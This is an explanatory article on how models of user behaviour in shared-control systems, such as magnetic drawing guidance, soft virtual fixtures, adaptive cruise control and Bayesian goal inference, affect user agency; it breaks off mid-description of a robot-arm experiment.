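# Models of human behaviour in the control of intelligent systems, and what they do for user agency

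## What a user model in a controller is, and what user agency means

In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same task at the same time. For example, a driver presses the accelerator while the car's software also adjusts the speed, or someone edits a photo while the menu rearranges itself. The task belongs to the person, called the user. The machine, called the assistant, may be a robot, an interface or a software agent. Some assistants contain a user model, a component that predicts or explains the user's behaviour. It can be as small as one equation for how long a hand takes to reach a button, or as large as a neural network. Engineers usually add a user model so that the assistant can help sooner and get in the way less. It is harder to tell whether the model also gives the user more say over the task, partly because researchers use "agency" to mean several different things.

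### The control loop

Control theory is the study of how to influence a system that changes over time. At each time step a sensor measures the system's *state*, the numbers that describe it at that moment (for a car, its position and speed). The controller then applies an *input*, such as a change in acceleration, and the state changes in response:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the input, and $F$ the system's dynamics, the rule by which one state leads to the next. The controller measures the new state and uses it to choose the next input, which is called *feedback*. A controller without feedback runs "open-loop", playing back a fixed sequence of inputs whatever happens.

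To rank possible inputs, the designer writes down a *cost*, a number that grows as things go worse. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, turn the sign round and speak of *reward*. A rule that maps what the controller observes to an action is a *policy*. The cost of a single step is a poor guide, since braking late costs nothing now and a great deal two seconds later. A widely used method, model predictive control, therefore looks for the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost over a *planning horizon* of $N$ steps:

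$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\, c(x_{t+k}, u_{t+k})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later steps less weight, and designers usually add a cost for the state at the end of the horizon. The controller applies only the first input of the sequence, then measures the state and solves the problem again. This repetition matters in a shared task because the user may have done something unexpected in the meantime.

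All of this requires someone to know $F$. Where nobody does, or where chance plays a large part, researchers use a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. In the *partially observable* form, the controller receives only observations that are statistically related to the state. It therefore keeps a *belief*, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

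$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Users make almost any task partially observable. A camera can track a user's hand, but no sensor can directly measure which of two cups the user is reaching for. Suppose the assistant assigns each cup a probability of 0.5, and the hand then moves in a way that is three times as likely if the left cup is the goal. The assistant's probability for the left cup rises to 0.75.

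### Where the user goes in the loop

A driver presses the accelerator to overtake while the car's controller is holding the speed at 100 km/h. An engineer can include the driver in the equations in three different ways.

The oldest model treats the driver as a disturbance, an unexplained term added to the dynamics: $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t) + w_t$. The controller then handles the driver's pedal input as it would a gust of wind. Feedback is designed to cancel disturbances, so unless someone adds an override, the controller brakes against the driver. *User Agency and System Automation in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Langerak, 2024), an ETH Zurich dissertation, finds a similar problem in haptic devices, which guide a person by pushing on the hand. Most run open-loop and so take no account of the user. Others use proportional-integral-derivative control, which reacts to the present error, its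 accumulated sum and its rate of change. This method steers towards a fixed setpoint and treats any departure by the user as error.

Alternatively, the engineer can model the driver explicitly as an agent. The driver's action $h_t$ becomes a separate input to the dynamics, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, h_t)$, and a rule predicts $h_t$ from the situation and the driver's likely goal. The controller can then plan for the driver to spend ten seconds at 115 km/h while overtaking. How much this helps the driver depends on the cost function as much as on the model. If the cost function still penalises every departure from 100 km/h, a better forecast of the overtaking manoeuvre just lets the controller brake earlier.

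The last option is to write no equation for the driver and instead feed the driver's recent actions into a learned policy, $u_t = \pi(x_t, h_{t-1}, h_{t-2}, \dots)$. Training adjusts the policy's weights (its internal numbers) until the control inputs it produces earn a high reward. If drivers who press the pedal in a certain way are usually about to overtake, a policy that responds to this pattern earns more reward, so training encodes the pattern in the weights, even though the assistant never outputs a prediction about the driver.

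### Explicit and implicit models

User models range from *explicit* to *implicit*. An explicit model, such as a stated model of the driver, is separate from the control rule and has parts that someone can inspect, like goals, penalties on effort or error rates. An implicit model is knowledge of the user that exists only in a policy's weights.

Fitts' law is at the explicit end. It gives the time a person needs to point at a target as $T = a + b \log_2(2D/W)$, where $D$ is the distance to the target and $W$ is its width. A designer can read the constants $a$ and $b$, notice that they are wrong for a user with a tremor, and change them. The policy behind the adaptive toolbar in Langerak's dissertation is at the implicit end, because it chooses what to display without forecasting the user's next click.

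A neural network that predicts the user's next action falls between an explicit and an implicit model. It is separate from the control rule, and anyone can check its predictions against what the user does next, so it can be tested like an explicit model. But it has no distinct part for the goal, the effort or the error rate, so when a prediction fails, it is hard to tell whether the network misrepresented the user's goal or their skill. This makes it almost as hard to repair as an implicit model. Some adaptive interfaces are closer to the implicit end. In these, a network first compresses the user's behaviour into a few numbers with no assigned meaning, and a second stage uses those numbers to choose the adaptation.

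The terms used around this scale are easy to misread. "Model-free" can mean that a controller has no model of the user at all, not even an implicit one. *Leveraging Systems and Control Theory for Social Robotics* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants met a small humanoid robot, Nao, under two controllers in counterbalanced order. One contained a personalised model of the participant. The other, described as model-free, was a set of rules that included nothing learned about the person. In *Control Without Control* (2026), a paper on assistive robots, "implicit control" means that the robot acts on signals such as posture, gaze or heart rate instead of commands. Such a robot could still have a fully explicit model of what a glance means.

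*Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) argues for explicit models over black-box controllers trained end to end. A black-box controller depends entirely on training for its reliability, and the paper argues that training is unlikely to be enough when interactions with people are ambiguous and keep changing. An explicit model commits the robot to one interpretation of what the person intends, which person and robot can use as common ground. The model has to be light enough to update in real time but rich enough to represent social behaviour, a problem the paper acknowledges is unsolved. This is a position paper based on a review of earlier work. Langerak gives the main reason to prefer a learned policy, which is that people are hard to describe in equations and a learned policy doesn't require the engineer to try.

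### What "agency" covers

People use "agency" to mean that the user has the power to decide the outcome, that the assistant follows the user's intent, or that the user feels in control. Any one of these can occur without the others. A robot that correctly guesses that someone wants tea and brings it unasked has followed their intent, but the person decided nothing. A passenger who picks the destination of a driverless taxi decides the outcome but may feel no control over the journey.

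Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) from 1990 to 2022 and found that only 58 explicitly defined agency or autonomy. They sorted all 161 papers by the meaning they used, stated or implied. In 122 papers, agency involved *execution*, carrying out the action oneself. In 99 it involved *decision*, making the choice. In 41 it involved *self-congruence*, an outcome in line with the user's goals and values, whether or not the user helped bring it about. Most papers fell into more than one category.

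Shared control can separate making a decision from carrying it out. Bennett and colleagues describe multiplayer games in which one player gives the orders and another carries them out. Reports from these games were ambiguous about who had more agency, because one player made the decisions while the other could visibly affect the game world. Studies of people in supported living were clearer. They linked doing things for oneself to a stronger sense of self, so having the final say did not fully make up for losing the action. When an assistant takes over the movement and leaves the choice of goal to the user, the user likewise keeps the decision but loses the action.

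The review also separates *material* agency, the influence a person really has, from the *experience* of it. Eighty papers dealt only with material agency, 46 only with the experience, and 33 with both. Psychologists call this experience the *sense of agency*, which *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* defines as the feeling of being the origin of one's actions and of controlling their consequences. Automation tends to weaken it, according to many studies cited in that paper, partly because it becomes unclear who is in control.

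People can feel more agency without having more control. In two of the studies that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, electrodes contracted participants' muscles to produce a response before they could make it themselves. Participants felt more agency when the stimulation was delayed slightly, even though it still came before their own reaction and they had caused the movement no more than before. Designers have long aimed for the feeling of control. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's rule that interfaces should support an "internal locus of control", on the ground that users "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge". An assistant could satisfy a literal reading of that rule while making most of the decisions. Questionnaires about felt control therefore cannot by themselves establish that users have agency in the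 sense of actual power over what is done and how it turns out.

Engineering projects with similar aims can define agency so differently that a device could meet either definition without meeting the other. *Dynamic Drawing Guidance via Electromagnetic Haptic Feedback* (2019), an early paper on the magnetic pen in Langerak's dissertation, defines user agency as users staying in control of their own actions while the system only supports them. The magnet may give feedback but should never control the hand, and users keep their own speed and style. This definition concerns how the action is carried out. *Control Without Control* focuses on the user's experience, defining a sense of control as the user's perception that their behaviour meaningfully influences the robot.

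Agency can also involve trade-offs between short-term freedom and longer-term goals. For example, some people block distracting websites on their own computers, giving up freedom in the next hour to pursue what they want from the month. Bennett and colleagues found few papers that examined such trade-offs. A controller that plans only a few seconds ahead cannot account for them unless its cost function includes the longer-term goal.

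### Between the tool and the automaton

The dissertation presents the design problem as a choice between two unsatisfactory extremes, full automation and a pure tool. Full automation promises efficiency, but Langerak notes that it is notoriously hard to perfect and that its inevitable failures damage both usability and people's sense of determining their own actions. Even when it works well by its own measure, it can override the person, as when a drawing aid makes a drawing more accurate but less like what someone meant to express. A pure tool leaves everything to the user and adds nothing to their abilities. The conflict is sharpest over a *shared variable*, a quantity that user and assistant both change at once, such as the speed of a car or the position of a pen, because it is then unclear whose variable it is.

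Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, objects in *Agency plus Automation* (2019) to treating automation as the natural goal, arguing that the long focus on purely automated methods neglects promising designs in which computation enriches people's intellectual work without replacing it. In *Agency + Automation* (2021), he quotes an early version of this idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote in 1960 that once machine translation researchers settle for a partnership between machine and human editor, the decisive problem is to find the best division of labour between them.

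Heer's own answer is to combine a *shared representation*, a description of the task that both the person and the algorithm can read and change, with models that predict what the person can do and is about to do. In the data-cleaning tool Wrangler, for example, the user highlights part of a table and an algorithm predicts which transformations the user might intend. The user then previews these and picks or adjusts one. In control-loop terms, the policy outputs a proposal and only the user's choice changes the state, so the user can dismiss a wrong prediction at a glance. *Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018) reports that users welcomed suggestions after starting something themselves, but often passed over unprompted ones because they preferred to keep the initiative.

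Users who keep the final choice may still put less thought into it when a system makes recommendations. With Voyager, a tool that recommends charts related to the one on screen, people saw over four times as many combinations of variables as with existing tools. One user, who still made every choice, told the researchers that the recommendations were so good that "I start thinking less", and was not sure this was a good thing.

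A controller for a moving pen or car cannot wait for a click, as Wrangler and Voyager can. For such cases, Langerak claims that controllers account better for user agency when they include an explicit or implicit model of the user's behaviour, because they can then plan around the user's predicted actions. In support, he reports greater accuracy and user preference for the magnetic pen, and fewer user actions for the adaptive toolbar. These results are good evidence that the systems help, but weaker evidence about agency, since an interface can reduce the number of clicks by deciding more on the user's behalf. He also names limits that both systems share. Each needs an objective that someone can write down, which is easy for tracing a line but hard for browsing or creative work. Neither explicitly models how people adapt to the assistant, or allows for the period when a user is still learning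 how it works.

His other main point is that the balance between agency and automation depends on hardware and interface design as well as on the algorithm. Most devices that push on the hand use mechanical arms, gloves or exoskeletons. The user feels their friction even when the power is off, and no control algorithm can remove it. Langerak and his collaborators therefore built Omni, a device with no mechanical linkage. Three coils wound into a single sphere act on a small permanent magnet inside a hand-held tool, and they exert no force on the tool when the current is off. The first version could push with up to 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, and the second with up to 2. The second version also located the tool using eight magnetic sensors in its base, with an average error of 6.9 millimetres while the coils were active, so it didn't need external tracking cameras.

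In the magnetic pen, the mechanics and the algorithm affect each other. An electromagnet moves beneath the drawing surface. Langerak explains in *Research Statement* that a strong magnet takes away the user's sense of autonomy if it is too close to the pen, and gives no guidance the user can feel if it is too far away. The controller has to keep the magnet between these distances while the user moves the pen freely.

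## Physical guidance that models the user's movement and effort

MagPen helps a user trace a shape by pulling a magnetic pen towards a path. The user draws on ordinary paper with a ballpoint that has a small ring magnet in its shaft. A touchpad under the paper records the pen's position, and an electromagnet moves beneath the touchpad on a motorised carriage from a 3D printer. MagPen's closest predecessor, dePENd, moved a permanent magnet along the shape at a fixed pace and dragged the pen with it. MagPen's controller can also turn its magnet down or off, so it can guide the pen without dragging it.

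### One cycle of the controller

The controller needs to know how strongly the magnet pulls at each distance. A full simulation of the magnetic field would take too long, so *Dynamic Drawing Guidance via Electromagnetic Haptic Feedback* treats both magnets as points and derives a formula for the sideways force on the pen:

$$F = \alpha F_0\,\frac{(d/h)\,(4 - d^2/h^2)}{(1 + d^2/h^2)^{7/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the horizontal distance between the magnet and the pen, $h$ is the vertical distance between them (2.7 cm), $\alpha$ is the magnet's strength setting from 0 to 1, and $F_0$ is about half a newton. The force is zero when the magnet is directly below the pen, peaks when the magnet is about 1 cm to the side, and drops to zero again at about 5.4 cm.

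At the start of each cycle, the system measures the pen's position. A Kalman filter then predicts the pen's motion over the next ten time steps. The filter is a standard method that combines a linear model of motion with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less noisy.

Next, the controller plans. It describes the path as $s(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the distance travelled along it, and it looks for the magnet movements, strengths and values of $\theta$ with the lowest total cost. The point $s(\theta)$ is the target towards which the magnet should pull the pen. The cost of one step has three parts:

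$$J = \underbrace{w_c e_c^2 + w_l e_l^2}_{\text{path}} \;\underbrace{-\, w_\theta \theta + w_v (\Delta\dot\theta)^2}_{\text{progress}} \;+\; \underbrace{w_f \lVert F_{\text{des}} - F \rVert^2 + w_d d^2 + w_\alpha \alpha^2}_{\text{force}}$$

The path part penalises the distance from the pen to the target point, split into a contour error $e_c$, measured across the path, and a lag error $e_l$, measured along it, so that a designer can weight the two differently. The progress part rewards a larger $\theta$, which keeps the target slightly ahead of the pen, and penalises sudden changes in the target's speed. In the force part, the desired force $F_{\text{des}}$ acts like a spring between the pen and the target point. It is strong when the pen is far away and falls to zero as the pen reaches the target. The last two terms keep the magnet near the pen and discourage high power when moving the magnet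 closer would be enough.

The rest of the cycle is ordinary model predictive control. The controller totals the cost over the ten steps, applies the first step of the best plan and starts again. Finding the plan takes 7.4 milliseconds on average, and including hardware delays, the magnet responds to the pen within about 20 milliseconds.

Langerak counts MagPen's user model as explicit, but the model is very small. It is a Kalman filter that extrapolates the hand's motion, and it doesn't represent what the user wants or how much effort they are willing to make. *Dynamic Drawing Guidance* acknowledges that the filter isn't an accurate model of a user and relies on frequent measurement to correct the filter's mistakes. The controller forecasts the hand's motion before it plans the magnet's pull, so the forecast leaves out any effect of that pull on the hand.

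### A path without a timetable

This method is called model predictive contouring control, and engineers had already used it for industrial machines, model racing cars and camera drones. Ordinary model predictive control follows a schedule of where the pen should be at each moment. In the contouring version, the controller also chooses $\theta$, so the target can speed up, slow down or stop with the pen.

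Suppose a user is drawing a circle 30 cm in circumference, on a schedule of 5 cm per second, and pauses for two seconds to look at it. The scheduled point is now 10 cm further on, a third of the way round. dePENd's method moves the magnet there too, about 8 cm from the pen in a straight line, which is too far for the user to feel anything. Ordinary predictive control keeps the magnet close to the pen but pulls towards the scheduled point, across the inside of the circle. MagPen's method keeps the target just ahead of the pen.

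Twelve people drew the outline of a dog with each of the three methods, in varied order. The pen was on average 4.1 mm from the path with the dePENd method, 3.9 mm with the scheduled controller and 2.0 mm with the free timetable. (The 6.2 mm reported for MagPen in the conclusion of Langerak's dissertation is the distance from the pen to the target point, not to the path.) With the dePENd method, some participants lost the guidance, and one asked whether the system was on. The scheduled controller was the least popular, even though its magnet stayed within reach. "The system tries to push me in the wrong direction," one participant said. These users apparently disliked being pushed the wrong way more than losing the guidance.

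This is good evidence for dropping the timetable. Participants were told to draw at a roughly constant speed, which should have favoured the two scheduled methods, but those methods still did worse. The study provides little evidence about the user model, though. The main difference between MagPen and the scheduled controller was whether the target could progress freely, and no condition removed the Kalman filter. The study therefore can't show whether predicting the user's movement gave users more control, which is what Langerak claims for user models in general. It also didn't measure agency, beyond collecting comments such as "since I still had control".

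In a separate experiment, 12 people without professional drawing experience drew six shapes with and without guidance. Their sheet of paper showed only a starting point and, for the harder shapes, a few marks. Guidance reduced the average error across all six shapes from 3.7 to 2.2 mm. The error fell from 5.1 to 2.5 mm on a sine wave and from 3.8 to 2.3 mm on the dog, but guidance made no significant difference on a straight line.

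*Optimal Control for Electromagnetic Haptic Guidance Systems* (Langerak, Zárate and colleagues, 2020) reports the same two experiments with the same figures. The text gives the improvement as 66%, but the results by shape show an average error of 66% of the unguided level, so the reduction is about a third. The follow-up adds a path that can change at every step. In a drawing program on a tablet, the user places a virtual ruler or ellipse on the canvas and then feels the stylus pulled towards it. The user can therefore decide where the path goes as well as how fast to follow it.

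The system still limits the user's freedom of pace and shape. *Dynamic Drawing Guidance* reports that users slowed down to match the slow carriage, so the hardware partly restored the timing constraint that the algorithm had removed. The pen also tended to cut corners, and in simulation the error grew as the corners became sharper.

### Virtual fixtures and the Soft-Nash game

MagPen is a gentle example of a *virtual fixture*, a computer-generated guide for a tool, much like a ruler for a pencil. Fixtures can pull the tool along a path or keep it out of a forbidden region. Engineers have used them since the early 1990s in teleoperation, where a person controls a distant robot through a handheld device. *SoftNash* (Inui and Ryu, 2025) addresses the common complaint that conventional fixtures hold the tool on track with strong forces, so a user who leaves the path on purpose has to push against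 them.

The starting point is a *linear-quadratic game* between two players, the user and the assistant. "Linear" means that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs, and "quadratic" means that costs grow with the square of errors and forces. Each player's cost combines tracking error and effort. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can lower their cost by changing only their own behaviour.

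Inui and Ryu then add a third term to the assistant's cost, a penalty for departing from the user's command:

$$\ell_r = e^\top Q_r e + u_r^\top R_r u_r + \tau\,(u_r - \alpha u_h)^\top S\,(u_r - \alpha u_h)$$

Here $e$ is the tracking error, $u_r$ the assistant's force and $u_h$ the user's command. The matrices $Q_r$, $R_r$ and $S$ weight the different kinds of departure, and $\alpha$ scales the user's command (it is unrelated to the magnet's strength above). When the softness $\tau$ is 0, the penalty disappears and the assistant optimises only tracking and effort.

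The penalty has a probabilistic justification. Suppose the assistant's default policy is a bell curve of possible forces centred on the scaled command $\alpha u_h$. The designer penalises departures from this default using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the assistant's policy narrows to a single force, this penalty becomes the squared term above plus a constant. A narrower default bell curve gives a larger $S$, which increases the penalty for the same departure.

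To find the best force, the assistant also has to count future costs, which it approximates as $x^\top P x$ for a state $x$. The matrix $P$ comes from a Riccati equation, the usual tool for adding up future costs in linear-quadratic problems. The state changes according to $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_r$, and the minimum has a closed form:

$$u_r^* = -\left(R_r + \tau S + B^\top P B\right)^{-1}\left(B^\top P A\,x - \tau\alpha S\,u_h\right)$$

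The formula is easier to read for a pen that moves along a single line, with every constant set to 1. If the pen is a distance $x$ from the path, the assistant chooses $u$ to minimise

$$u^2 + \tau\,(u - u_h)^2 + (x + u)^2$$

The terms are the assistant's effort, its departure from the user's command, and the cost of where the pen ends up. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = \frac{\tau u_h - x}{\tau + 2}$$

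When the pen is 1 unit off the path and the user is pushing 1 unit further away, the assistant's force is $(\tau - 1)/(\tau + 2)$. The table shows this case beside two others, in which the user does not push or pushes back towards the path. Negative forces point towards the path.

| Softness $\tau$ | User pushes away | User does not push | User pushes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
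| 1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

At $\tau = 0$ the user's push does not affect what the assistant does. As $\tau$ rises, the assistant applies less correction of its own and adds more force in whatever direction the user is already pushing. A conventional fixture with its strength turned down would resist the user more weakly but would never help them leave the path.

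Setting $P$ to 1 is a simplification. With a tracking penalty of 1 and no softness, the Riccati equation gives $P \approx 1.6$, so the assistant would switch from resisting to helping at $\tau = 1.6$. The pattern is otherwise the same.

Inui and Ryu base their method on a two-player game and define a cost function for the user's tracking error and effort. However, the formula for the assistant's response includes neither term and takes the user's current command as given. The equation for the next state also omits the user's command, so the assistant plans as though the user's push will not move the pen. MagPen, by contrast, predicts the hand's motion but leaves out its own effect on the hand.

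### Testing eight levels of help

Inui and Ryu tested the method with 12 people, who used a haptic stylus to follow a target moving through three-dimensional space for 60 seconds at a time. Each person tried eight modes: a conventional fixture, six levels of softness and no assistance. After each trial they filled in questionnaires on workload (0 to 100) and sense of agency (1 to 7). The researchers also computed *conflict energy*, the work the assistant does against the stylus's motion. The averages were as follows.

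| Mode | Tracking error (mm) | Conflict energy (joules) | Workload | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | about 9 | 0.053 | 44.0 | 2.05 |
| $\tau = 0$ | about 9 | 0.040 | 43.9 | 2.68 |
| $\tau = 1$ | about 9 | 0.020 | 32.5 | 3.68 |
| $\tau = 2$ | about 9 | 0.012 | 26.8 | 5.39 |
| $\tau = 3$ | about 9 | 0.017 | 35.4 | 5.28 |
| $\tau = 5$ | about 11 | at most 0.014 | 44.7 | 5.66 |
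| $\tau = 8$ | about 14 | at most 0.014 | 57.8 | 6.18 |
| No assistance | about 15 | 0 | 65.0 | 6.37 |

The best setting seems to be around $\tau = 2$, where tracking was about as accurate as with the conventional fixture, conflict energy was 77% lower and workload was the lowest of all eight modes. Most of the gain in felt agency had also occurred by that setting. The agency score measures only felt control. It was highest with no assistance, where error and workload were worst, so a designer who maximised it would remove the assistant.

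Comparing many modes makes a chance finding more likely, so Inui and Ryu applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison. The conventional fixture's accuracy advantages over no assistance and over $\tau = 8$ remained significant after correction. The reduction in conflict per unit of force delivered also remained significant at $\tau = 1$, 2 and 3, where the ratio fell by about half, but not at $\tau = 5$ (p = 0.031 before correction, 0.185 after).

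None of the comparisons with the conventional fixture remained statistically significant on the "BalancedScore", which weights accuracy and lack of conflict equally. The score is an odd measure anyway, since no assistance scores higher (0.831) than the conventional fixture (0.761).

Inui and Ryu report that agency and workload differed across the eight modes overall, but they give no corrected tests between particular pairs of modes. The rise in agency from 2.05 to 5.39 is still hard to dismiss, because the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (1.52 to 2.58 and 4.98 to 5.81). The drop in workload is less certain. Each person had only one minute in each mode, which is little time to get used to it.

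A bigger problem is that users had no reason to leave the path during the task. The target determined where the stylus should be at each moment, and everyone was trying to stay on it. When the assistant opposed the stylus, it may often have been correcting a slip that the user would have wanted corrected, but conflict energy doesn't distinguish this from overruling a decision. The study shows that people prefer softer help with a goal they share with the assistant. It doesn't test the method with users who deviate on purpose, which is the case that motivated it.

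### Leaving some of the driving to the driver

An older design handles disagreement by handing the task back to the user. In *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2003), working at a Nissan research laboratory, studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and a set gap behind a slower car. Their user model is a theory of the driver's *mental models*, the internal pictures people use to predict events and choose actions. In this theory, a driver manages speed with three separate skills: holding a speed, following at a comfortable gap, and braking to avoid a collision. Drivers switch between these skills based on two quantities they can perceive. *Time headway* is the gap divided by the driver's own speed, and *time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed. At 20 metres per second, a driver 30 metres behind another car has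 a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 6 seconds.

Goodrich and Boer drew two design rules from this. The first is that the automation's limits should coincide with the limits of the driver's own skills. Cruise control should hold a speed and follow the car ahead, but leave emergency braking entirely to the driver. Drivers already know from experience when ordinary following is no longer enough and they must brake hard, so they can use the same cues to tell when the system has reached its limit. If the system also did some of the emergency braking, its limit would fall at a point that drivers had never learned to recognise.

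One study looked for the boundary between normal driving and braking in a simulator, where people drove with cruise control on and cars cut in front of them at random intervals. A rule based on headway and time to collision correctly separated the two in over 85% of cases. In a second experiment, professional drivers on a test track reacted as though the car ahead had just cut in, and the rule produced one false alarm and no misses.

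These experiments support the idea of a natural boundary between following and braking. The evidence that automation should stop at that boundary is less direct, because Goodrich and Boer did not compare systems with different limits. They rely partly on Nilsson's 1995 simulator study of a cruise control that did some braking itself, in which most drivers waited for a warning before intervening.

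The second rule is that the automation should drive as people do. The professional drivers first matched the speed of the car in front and then settled into a comfortable gap. Test drivers rejected an automatic controller that braked hard when the closing speed was small, and another that braked, coasted and braked again. Goodrich and Boer compare the results of two drivers, who settled at significantly different headways, so a system that copied an average driver could still feel wrong to a particular driver.

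Engineers use this model while designing the car. On the road, the cruise control doesn't need to predict what the driver will do, because pressing the brake switches it off until the driver turns it back on. This lets the driver clearly overrule it, but also removes all of its help. MagPen and Soft-Nash let the user disagree with the guidance for a moment without losing it.

But they can do this only because someone has already given them the path. The 2020 version of MagPen accepts a new path at any step, but the user or another program still has to supply it. Suppose a user tracing the dog moves the pen a centimetre outside the line at the ear. The user may have slipped, or may have decided to give the dog longer ears. MagPen's desired pull grows with the distance in both cases. A soft enough Soft-Nash fixture would push outwards with the hand either way, which helps with the longer ear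 but makes the slip worse. Langerak acknowledges that MagPen assumes a compliant user, and Inui and Ryu acknowledge that their method represents intent only as a scaled copy of the current command. An assistant would need to estimate what the user is trying to draw in order to treat the slip and the longer ear differently.

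## Inferring the user's goal and helping before it is certain

A user steering a robot arm towards one of two cups doesn't usually say which one they want, but their joystick movements are evidence, since people mostly push towards the thing they are trying to reach. To use that evidence, the assistant needs a model of how a user with each goal would move. The model also has to allow for mistakes, because if it gave zero probability to a push in the wrong direction, a single slip would permanently rule out the cup the user wants.

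### The noisily rational user

The usual choice is a *noisily rational* user, who picks better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. For each goal $g$, the designer assigns a cost $C_g(u)$ to every input $u$ that the user could give. The probability of an input rises exponentially as its cost falls:

$$P(u \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta C_g(u')}}$$

The sum runs over all possible inputs, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how much cost matters to the user. At $\beta = 0$ the user chooses inputs at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the lowest-cost input. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, cite earlier work showing that the exponential form minimises the worst-case error in prediction, and that designers can learn the costs from recordings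 of people doing the task.

Each new input $u_t$ updates the assistant's belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(g) = \frac{P(u_t \mid g)\, b_{t-1}(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u_t \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g')}$$

This is the belief update for partially observable problems, simplified because the hidden part of the state, the user's goal, does not change between steps.

With two cups it is easiest to follow the ratio between the two beliefs. Suppose the user can push towards A or towards B, and a push towards the wrong cup wastes 1 unit of cost. The sums in the denominator are then equal for both cups and cancel, so after a push towards A

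$$\frac{b_t(A)}{b_t(B)} = e^{\beta}\,\frac{b_{t-1}(A)}{b_{t-1}(B)}$$

A push towards B divides the ratio by the same factor. If the assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 in each cup and $\beta$ is 1, the first push towards A makes the ratio 2.72 and the belief in A 0.73. The second push raises that belief to 0.88 and the third to 0.95. If $\beta$ is 3, a single push raises it to 0.95.

A user with $\beta = 1$ pushes towards the wrong cup 27% of the time, and a user with $\beta = 3$ only 5% of the time. Suppose a user with a tremor slips 27% of the time, but the designer has set $\beta$ to 3 and lets the robot take over once its belief in a cup reaches 0.9. The robot will then take over after the first push, when its belief is 0.95. On 27% of attempts it will head for the wrong cup, and the user will have to work against it because of a single slip.

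With $\beta$ correctly set to 1, the robot takes over only when the pushes towards one cup outnumber the pushes towards the other by three. It then picks the wrong cup on about 5% of attempts, but this user needs about six pushes on average to get there. A $\beta$ that is too low has the opposite fault, since the assistant keeps waiting for evidence it already has and the user does work that the robot could have done. (Some people also err in systematic ways that no value of $\beta$ can describe.)

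### Using the whole path

Single pushes are a simplification, because a user's path so far usually says more than their latest movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, apply the same exponential model to the whole path from the start $S$ to the current position $U$. Under a simplifying assumption about the cost function, the belief in a goal becomes

$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g)\,\exp\!\big(-[\,C(\text{path}) + C^*(U \to g) - C^*(S \to g)\,]\big)$$

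where $C^*$ is the cost of the best route between two points. The bracket is the size of the detour: what the user has spent so far, plus the least they must still spend, minus what the best route would have cost from the beginning.

For example, suppose cost equals distance, and one cup is 4 units from the start and another is 10 units away. The user moves 5 units straight towards the far cup and is now 5 units from it, but only 3 units from the near one. The formula gives the far cup a probability of 0.98, because the user's route to it is direct, while reaching the near cup by this route would take 8 units instead of 4. A rule that picks the nearest object would choose the near cup.

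Dragan and Srinivasa compared path-based and nearest-object prediction on recordings of eight people steering a robot arm. The path-based method identified the right object for a significantly larger part of each movement. The right object was always the farther of two, which is the worst case for a nearest-object rule, but the researchers judged that the path-based method would still have done better if the nearer object had been the target half the time. When two objects lie in a line, the path-based method wrongly favours the one at the back, because a small wobble on the way adds proportionally more to the short trip than to the long one.

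In principle, the assistant could use the same calculation to distinguish a slip of the pen from a decision to give the dog longer ears. A brief movement outside the line would hardly change its belief about the user's goal, while a steady outward curve would change it a lot. But "longer ears" would have to be on the assistant's list of possible goals. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals on the list, so a user who wants something else gets help towards the wrong goal.

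### Blending the user's input with a prediction

Once the assistant has a likely goal, it has to decide how far to act on it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance in general as *policy blending*, in which the robot carries out a weighted average of the user's input $u$ and the action $r$ that the assistant predicts the user wants:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha\, r$$

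The arbitration weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the assistant does. Many older methods fit this formula. A virtual fixture, for instance, blends the user's input with the same input projected onto the path. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that $\alpha$ should depend on the context, and above all on the assistant's confidence in its prediction.

Designers must still choose how much help to give at each level of confidence. In Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment, eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their own arm in front of a motion tracker, and had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. A *timid* rule raised $\alpha$ with confidence but never gave the assistant full control. An *aggressive* rule gave it full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. To vary whether the prediction was right, the researchers told the assistant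 the goal in half the tasks. In the other half, they had it predict the nearer object until the user had clearly moved towards the farther one.

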